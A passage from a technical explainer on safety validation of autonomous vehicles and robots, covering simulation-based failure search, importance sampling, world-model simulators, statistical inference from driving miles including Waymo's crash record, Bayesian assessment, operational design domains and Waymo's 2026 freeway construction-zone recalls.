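| B | 5.0, 3.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.8 | 1.7 | −0.3 |

The negative score means that run B broke the specification. Run A passed, but its low score makes it a good place to continue searching. If the pedestrian set off after 3 seconds in run A, and after 2.5 seconds in an earlier run that scored 1.4, the optimiser might try 3.5 seconds next. Results of only "pass" or "fail" would give no basis for choosing 3.5 seconds over any other value.

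For an "eventually" specification, the score uses the largest value in the run instead of the smallest, because one good moment is enough.

Some scores give the optimiser little help. In the ACAS X proofs, for example, two aircraft avoid a near-collision as long as either their horizontal or their vertical distance is large enough. The score at any moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 feet and the vertical distance minus 100 feet. If the aircraft are 2,500 feet apart horizontally and 110 feet apart vertically, the score is 2,000. It is still 2,000 if they fly at the same altitude, so it doesn't show the optimiser that altitude matters. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, such as smoothing the score or searching on each quantity separately.

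### Describing a family of scenes

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. For example, a Scenic program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might draw the gaps between cars from a distribution and pick the location at random from all three-lane roads in a city. The programmer can also add constraints that every scene must meet.

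Fremont and colleagues tested a scene in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates partway. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, and pauses for 1 to 3 seconds. Every value in each range is equally likely.

People can read such a program and criticise it as a model of the environment. They can see, for example, that the pedestrian in this one never runs.

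Other languages let engineers specify what should happen and leave the details to a computer. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) combines a logic solver with a motion planner to turn descriptions written in one of these languages, OpenSCENARIO DSL, into simulations.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

An optimiser that controls a simulated pedestrian may soon make them sprint into the side of a stationary robot. This gives a negative score, but engineers learn almost nothing from the collision. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely failure, given a model of how probable each disturbance is. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes how the method treats this search as a Markov decision process and solves it with reinforcement learning. The learning program controls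 the environment rather than the robot, and at each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in someone's speed. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing unlikely disturbances.

The search can rank failures correctly only if the engineers' probabilities are roughly right. Suppose they estimate that a pedestrian sprints at the robot in 1 encounter in 100,000 and hesitates in 1 in 50, and that the camera misses a hesitating pedestrian 1 time in 100. If both the sprint and the missed hesitation end in a collision, the search ranks the missed hesitation first because, at 1 in 5,000, it is 20 times as likely. But if the camera actually misses a hesitating pedestrian only 1 time in 10,000, the sprint is the more likely cause of a collision.

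### Making rare events frequent

Engineers could estimate how often a system fails by simulating ordinary conditions and counting the failures, but they might need millions of runs to get even a few. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then corrects the estimate by weighting each failure by the probability of that run in ordinary conditions divided by its probability in the modified simulator.

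Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the robot on 1 trip in 1,000, and engineers raise this to 1 trip in 2 in the simulator. They run 1,000 trips and count 50 collisions, all after a pedestrian stepped out. The uncorrected collision rate is 5%. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need about 530,000 trips to estimate the rate as precisely.

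The method can give a badly wrong estimate if engineers make the wrong events frequent. Trips on which nobody steps out are now about half as common as in ordinary conditions, so each has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single collision on one of those trips would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. If the simulator never produces some kind of dangerous event, the estimate leaves it out.

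In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide which surrounding cars should do something dangerous, and when, while the other cars drive normally. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because in most moments of driving no crash is near and there is nothing to learn. After the team removed those moments from the training data (99.3% of all time steps in the simpler version), the training worked.

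On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, including those for each type of crash, agreed with the rates from 234 million simulations of normal traffic. The method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimated rate, compared with 190 million in normal traffic, so it was about 2,100 times faster.

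They also drove a real car around two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision. They estimated that normal traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, so their method was more than 100,000 times faster. Because the other vehicles were virtual, these tests provide little evidence of how well the car's sensors detect real traffic.

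The corrected estimate is the one engineers would eventually get from simulating normal traffic. It matches real traffic only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Feng and colleagues based those drivers on recorded data, but they varied only the vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving other factors such as weather to later work.

### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont and colleagues checked whether simulated results carry over to a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and ran 1,294 simulations of the hesitating pedestrian. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and about 2% of the simulations broke it. They chose seven test cases and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. "Marginal" cases passed in simulation, but the timing of the pedestrian's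 movements was close to that in failing cases.

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
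| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of simulated failures were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs of simulated successes were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, the exact 95% intervals would be wide even if the runs were independent, at 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to nearly 100% for the successes.

The 93.3% also leaves room for many missed failures, because simulated successes were much more common than simulated failures. If the same rates applied to all 1,294 simulations, about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the simulated successes. The second number is probably too high, since the researchers deliberately included marginal cases, but most of the real failures could still be among the tests the car passed in simulation.

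The one simulated success that turned out unsafe, in Marginal 3, had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven cases, so engineers could not have spotted the danger from its score alone. The researchers had classed it as marginal because small changes in the pedestrian's timing led to failures, which suggests that engineers should also check the scores of neighbouring scenes.

The track tests helped show why the car failed. Before the collision, its software had lost track of the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the software alternated between giving way and going first. In the remaining run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

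If the gap between simulation and reality had a known limit, engineers could extend a guarantee from simulation to the real world. For example, if the real distance never differed from the simulated one by more than 1 metre, any simulated score above 1 would mean that the real run is safe. Fremont and colleagues replayed four track runs in the simulator, using the dummy's actual timing, and measured the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths. It was equivalent to 5 to 11 metres or seconds, which they considered too large for such a guarantee.

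### How often simulators miss real failures

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. A simulator can produce false alarms, which are failures that don't happen in reality, and these waste engineers' time. It can also miss real failures and so give engineers false confidence, which is the more serious problem for safety.

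Recent measurements suggest that simulation often misses real failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared simulated tests of a small robot with physical ones. The simulation reproduced about 67% of the physical failures, but 28 disturbances that seemed harmless in simulation sent the real robot out of bounds. The paper suggests that friction, lighting or sensor noise may explain the difference.

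A more detailed simulator can reveal failures that a simpler one misses. *SimFusion* (2026) took a sample of tests that driving systems had passed in a fast, simple simulator and repeated them in a slower, more detailed one. The systems failed 20% of the repeated tests in one case study and 16% in another. These figures come from comparing two simulators, so they don't show how many failures the detailed one misses.

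Some researchers use several simulators to remove false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as real only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This saves time, but it does not catch failures that all three miss. It can also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

The software may also change between the simulator and the car. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that a neural network may behave differently after they convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

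Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement from a list covering sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Showing that simulated images look realistic, for instance, doesn't establish that a car would brake at the same moment in simulation and in reality.

A simulator can reduce the number of real tests needed, even if its results are consistently too high or too low. *Sim2Val* (2025) simulates events from real drives and uses the correlation between the real and simulated results. Suppose the average clearance in 500 real events was 3.0 metres. The simulator gives an average of 2.8 metres for the same events and 2.6 for 10,000 others. The 500 events were probably easier than average, so engineers should lower their estimate of 3.0 metres. A constant error in the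 simulator cancels out, because the correction uses only the difference between 2.8 and 2.6. If the squared correlation is 0.5, the method can at best halve the variance of the estimate, as doubling the number of real tests would.

### Simulators learned from video

People have to build every object in a conventional simulator and specify how it moves. Since 2025, developers of cars and robots have increasingly used world models, which are neural networks that learn from video to predict what a camera will record next.

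*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind built to test a two-armed robot. The simulator is Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, trained further on recordings of robots. Given the current images from the robot's four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, it generates the images that should follow. The robot's control program, or policy, uses these images to choose its next movements, which go back into the video model, so the policy runs in a closed loop without a physical robot.

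The researchers compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks, using more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

The researchers then used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with a pair of scissors still inside. The real robot did the same when they recreated the scenes with props. Searching for failures may be the best use of a learned simulator, because engineers can confirm each suspected failure with a few careful physical tests.

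*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a world model and found a correlation of 0.989 between their scores and a leaderboard based on real trials. All the tests took about 100 hours on a graphics processor. A vision-language model scored the attempts and gave partial credit for progress, so that a glitch in the video wouldn't make a good attempt count as a failure. Jeon and colleagues also tested the policies in generated scenes such as a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel, and found a correlation of 0.970. But this was with the same leaderboard, so it doesn't show how the robots would perform in a real mine.

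A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is enough for choosing the best policy but not for deciding whether it is safe. If three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real trials and the simulator predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is less than half the true rate.

Simulators that overestimate a policy's success are more dangerous than those that underestimate it. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on four tasks, but policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that world models can hallucinate successes, such as a video of a gripper lifting an object it missed. Training on failed attempts reduced these hallucinations. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on autonomous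 robot play and reached a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates, while other models reproduced only a narrow range of failures.

A simulator can also match a policy's success rate but misrepresent how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduced how policies fail, at what stage, and under which conditions success turns into failure. It found gaps even in the model that tracked success rates best. Engineers who relied on that model might fix the wrong fault or approve a robot for conditions it can't handle.

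Companies have published less evidence that simulated driving matches real driving. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera images and lidar measurements (distances measured with laser pulses). Its engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. They have simulated a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. In its announcement, Waymo doesn't say how often the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road, which would be hard to check for a tornado. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve reports that test results in its GAIA-3 model closely match those from real driving.

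Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Benchmark* why self-driving cars need closed-loop tests, in which each decision affects the next. They trained a driving program to score well on the routes it planned from recorded scenes, and its score rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But when it drove in a generated world that responded to its decisions, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The car follows only the start of each planned route before planning again, so a small error in speed can add up if it is repeated in each plan.

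### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, engineers have learned nothing about scenes outside their description. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, the pedestrian always walks at 1 metre per second, so running more of them wouldn't reveal what the car does when a child runs across the road. A world model can generate a wider range of scenes, but someone still has to request a running child or write a program that requests one.

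For scenes covered by the description, the conclusion depends on how the engineers chose which ones to test. If they drew 10,000 at random and found no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.03%. The same calculation doesn't apply to 10,000 scenes chosen by an optimiser, because the optimiser may have taken most of them from one small part of the description.

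An error shared by the simulator and the controller is harder to notice. Suppose the delivery robot's designers use its dry-pavement braking rate, 1.5 metres per second squared, in both the controller and the simulator. The robot then stops in time in every simulated scene, and the search can't find the collision on wet leaves. Learned systems can share errors too. If a driving program and a world model both learned from recordings made in dry cities, the program may handle snow badly and the world model may generate snow that is too easy to drive on.

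Physical tests can expose such errors, and even a few may help a lot. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) tested failure prediction on two real systems. Accuracy was 11% for one and 36% for the other with simulation alone, and rose to 89% and 100% with a limited amount of data from the real systems. But the data have to come from conditions in which the shared assumption is false, so a week of braking tests on dry pavement would only confirm the figure of 1.5.

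## What can be inferred from hours and miles of operation

Developers can avoid modelling the environment by running a system in the real one and counting its failures. A street already has the wet leaves, running children and low sun that a simulator's designers may have left out, so nobody has to list these variables or assume a top speed for pedestrians. But real failures can hurt people, and the worst ones are so rare that counting them takes a very long time. The count also applies only to the system that was run and the conditions it ran in.

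### The 3/n rule

If a car has a probability p of failing in any given mile, and the miles are independent, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, which makes p about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a failure-free record would have had less than a 5% chance, so engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. The limit of 0.03% for 10,000 simulated scenes came from the same calculation.

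*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to US road deaths. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

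These figures may be too low, because miles are not fully independent. Cars in a fleet share software, so one fault or one unusual day can affect many of them, as the San Francisco power cut did. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free operation. A long record without failures may come from a very safe system, or from one that fails in clusters and hasn't reached the next cluster yet.

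### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers met this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and they would need more than one for a good estimate.

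A statistical model can project how a program's failure rate will fall as programmers remove bugs, but the program must still run long enough for those bugs to appear. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the projected failure rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years of running.

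Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

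The US rate of road deaths is much easier to test against than the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered. At 25 miles per hour, it is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, which is some 2,700 times as high. They also thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas a robotaxi company can have thousands of cars on the road.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These approximate totals follow from Waymo's published analysis of the cars' crashes. The row for deaths uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate, so it is only a rough guide for city streets.

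| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Deaths | 3 | No separate figure | Unknown |

Chance might move a count of 183 by about 27 in either direction, far less than the gap between 183 and 1,024. The three serious crashes are also far too few to be explained by luck. But deaths are too rare to support as firm a conclusion. If human drivers would have had three deaths on average, they would have had none about 5% of the time and at most one about 20% of the time. Having no deaths would therefore barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars cause fewer of them, and a single death would leave the question open. Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately.

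Waymo itself made this comparison with human drivers, using methods from peer-reviewed papers and crash data that anyone can download. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator regardless of fault. These reports include even trivial contact. In 41% of the reported crashes between vehicles or involving a single vehicle, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions, so Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

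The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This raises the human rate by nearly half, but even without it Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

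The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and distracted people and owners of old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this criticism. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

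The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the institute's researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that this was 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers, and that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage but chose its own crashes and human benchmark, so the close agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's methods didn't create the result.

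A crash rate still omits some kinds of harm. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's report that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. For example, a crash rate wouldn't include the 40-minute delay to an ambulance caused by stalled Waymos.

### When the software, the streets or the drivers change

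*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them, so every update resets the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can't assume an update improves the software, because an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be.

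Waymo combines the data from all its software versions, because splitting it would make each comparison weaker. The total therefore measures the effect its cars have had so far, and the company uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready. A new version can soon build its own injury record. In 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, three or four. If a new version were as bad as human drivers, the increase would be obvious. But human drivers would cause only about 0.05 deaths in that distance, so a new version could be several times as deadly as they are without the record showing it.

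The first few million miles in a new city can also be too few to judge how often serious crashes happen. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's results for its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Typical human drivers would average only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about 30% of the time. Even a record with no such crashes would therefore have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers.

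Results from other cities can help predict how safe a car will be in a new one. Waymo's cars have between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of the five areas, while the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Streets that are much more dangerous for human drivers seem to be only slightly more dangerous for Waymo's cars, which suggests that its record may carry over to similar cities. The results aren't evidence about snowy cities, because none of the five areas gets much snow. Converting a failure rate from one environment to another would require measuring the demands that each makes on the software, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody knew how to do that.

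Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison, so nobody could determine from them how its cars would handle freeway roadworks. KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) reports that problems with these roadworks were one reason the company withdrew from US freeways in November 2026.

Other drivers may also adapt to robotaxis, as children might to the delivery robot, for example by cutting in more often. Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate takes even more testing to estimate if it varies over time, because testers have to estimate it separately for each period. This is feasible for injuries. Waymo's latest total is 50 million miles higher than its previous one, and its cars would normally have about 34 injury crashes in that distance. A doubling to 67 would be hard to miss, though a rise to 40 could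 easily be chance.

### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Before a car drives on public roads, engineers usually know something about it from proofs, simulations and track tests. Bayesian reasoning combines that knowledge with mileage. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each rate predicts what happens on the road.

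Few engineers could justify a probability for every possible death rate. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. As long as nobody has died, that prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability at the human death rate, because miles without a death would rule out any higher rate more easily.

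The engineers therefore start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its goal. For 95% confidence they need odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car that meets the goal will almost certainly drive 69 million miles without causing a death, while a car with the human death rate has about a 47% chance of doing so. The first probability is about 2.1 times the second, so 69 million miles without a death are enough.

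With a weaker starting belief, the same formula requires many more miles:

| Starting confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

With 90% starting confidence, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles if a death occurs, instead of 69 million. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet its goal.

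The method can also apply evidence from one city or software version to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and its developers want to use it in city B. If they are certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, they need no further miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million miles in B, and if they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million needed in A because the developers start with only 80% confidence that B is no worse, whereas in A they started with 90% confidence that the car met its goal.

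*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

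Conservative analysis also can't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. If the log records failures without their type, an analyst who tries to be conservative can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The type may be difficult to record because, when a monitor makes a car brake, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct it with a model.

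### Does the starting belief decide the answer?

Zhao and colleagues' formula requires no driving at all if engineers start out 95% confident that the car meets its goal. One can reasonably object that the starting belief determines the result and the miles hardly matter. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem in 1993. In one of their examples, testers who want a 1,000-hour run to show that a program has even odds of lasting a million hours must essentially believe this before they begin. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

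Zhao and colleagues reply that a starting belief should come from experience, such as the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding if all n comparable projects succeeded and nothing else is known, so a 90% belief requires eight successes. But in the driverless car example, a design succeeds only if it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. By the 3/n rule, showing this for just one earlier design would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

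Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on a simpler safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional methods. Proofs like those about braking robots could then support the starting belief. But those proofs depend on assumptions about grip, sensors and other people's behaviour, so the starting belief would depend on the kind of environment model that road testing was meant to avoid.

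The objection is largely right about deaths at today's mileage, but it is weak for injuries. Even someone who began by giving Waymo's cars a one-in-a-million chance of being safer than human drivers would have to change their mind after 183 injury crashes instead of the 1,024 expected of human drivers, unless they distrusted the data or the comparison.

Developers can also limit how much harm a mistaken belief could do. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy cars in stages. At each stage, developers cautiously calculate the chance that the cars will get through a limited period without a failure, and they deploy more cars as safe driving raises that figure. The first cars still go out when the evidence is weakest, but there are few of them.

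## Operating limits, safety cases and approval

Deploying cars in stages limits how many people an unexpected fault can harm. Developers can also limit where and when the cars drive, so that less needs to be known about the environment. For example, if a robotaxi never drives on ice, its developers don't have to prove or test that it can stop on ice.

The stated conditions in which a system is meant to work are its operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the one that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for its robotaxis in November 2025:

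| Condition | Where Waymo may operate without a driver |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | Roads with any speed limit |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |

Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over somewhere safe, if they encounter situations outside their operating limits. It may also set tighter limits for some or all of its cars, such as keeping them off certain roads in bad weather.

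### Surprises inside the limits

These limits exclude snow and ice but allow many other conditions, including all rain, even when it is heavy enough to flood a road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that might cause Waymo's cars to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

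Engineers can divide an operational design domain into situations and test each one. Vázquez and colleagues did this for their simulated ship, using three attributes: the number of vessels of each of two kinds (none, few or many) and the time to a possible collision (short or long). These give 18 situations. Adding five more attributes with three values each would raise the number to 4,374, and these situations would still leave out any variable that nobody had listed.

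An operating limit helps only if the system or its operator can tell in time whether the system is within it. A car can use a map to stay off freeways, but to avoid freeways with closed lanes it needs up-to-date closure reports or has to detect the cones and signs itself.

Instructions from other people can also conflict with a vehicle's operating limits. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that police or transport officials may need to direct self-driving lorries onto a detour outside their normal route. If the detour is outside the approved area, the lorry has to either leave that area or disobey the instruction.

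### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 deals with a working sensor that can't cope with low sun, for example, or a rule that is wrong for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples for the delivery robot:

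| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A litter bin on dry pavement | Wet leaves |
| **Unknown** | A brass band that nobody thought of, but that the robot would avoid | Low winter sun, before anyone realises that it dazzles the camera |

Engineers can address a known hazard by improving the system or by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude it. They look for unknown hazards through simulation and road trials. Since they can never be sure they have found them all, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

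The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates how often a system will meet something new. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose that in 10,000 trips a delivery robot met 40 kinds of difficulty only once each. The chance that its next trip brings a new kind is then about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would meet something new on about four of them. Fixing the 40 known difficulties wouldn't change this figure, because it concerns difficulties that nobody has met yet. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous those difficulties will be, and it applies only if future trips resemble past ones.

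Standards for conventional software rely much more on a complete specification. DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, starts from requirements that the aircraft's system engineers supply. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to requirements. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If reverse thrust requires that the wheels are turning fast enough and that the pilot has pulled a lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

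Code that implements a bad requirement, such as the wheel-speed rule on Lufthansa Flight 2904, can pass all these tests. Aviation has a separate process for checking requirements, but it depends on engineers writing them down, and they can't write one for each learned number in a perception network. Tracing which code the tests run doesn't help much either, because the network does almost the same calculations on every image, so a few images may run all of its code.

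### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's approved limits included freeways and their construction zones. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

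Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto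 the shoulder before police blocked it.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV also stressed that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

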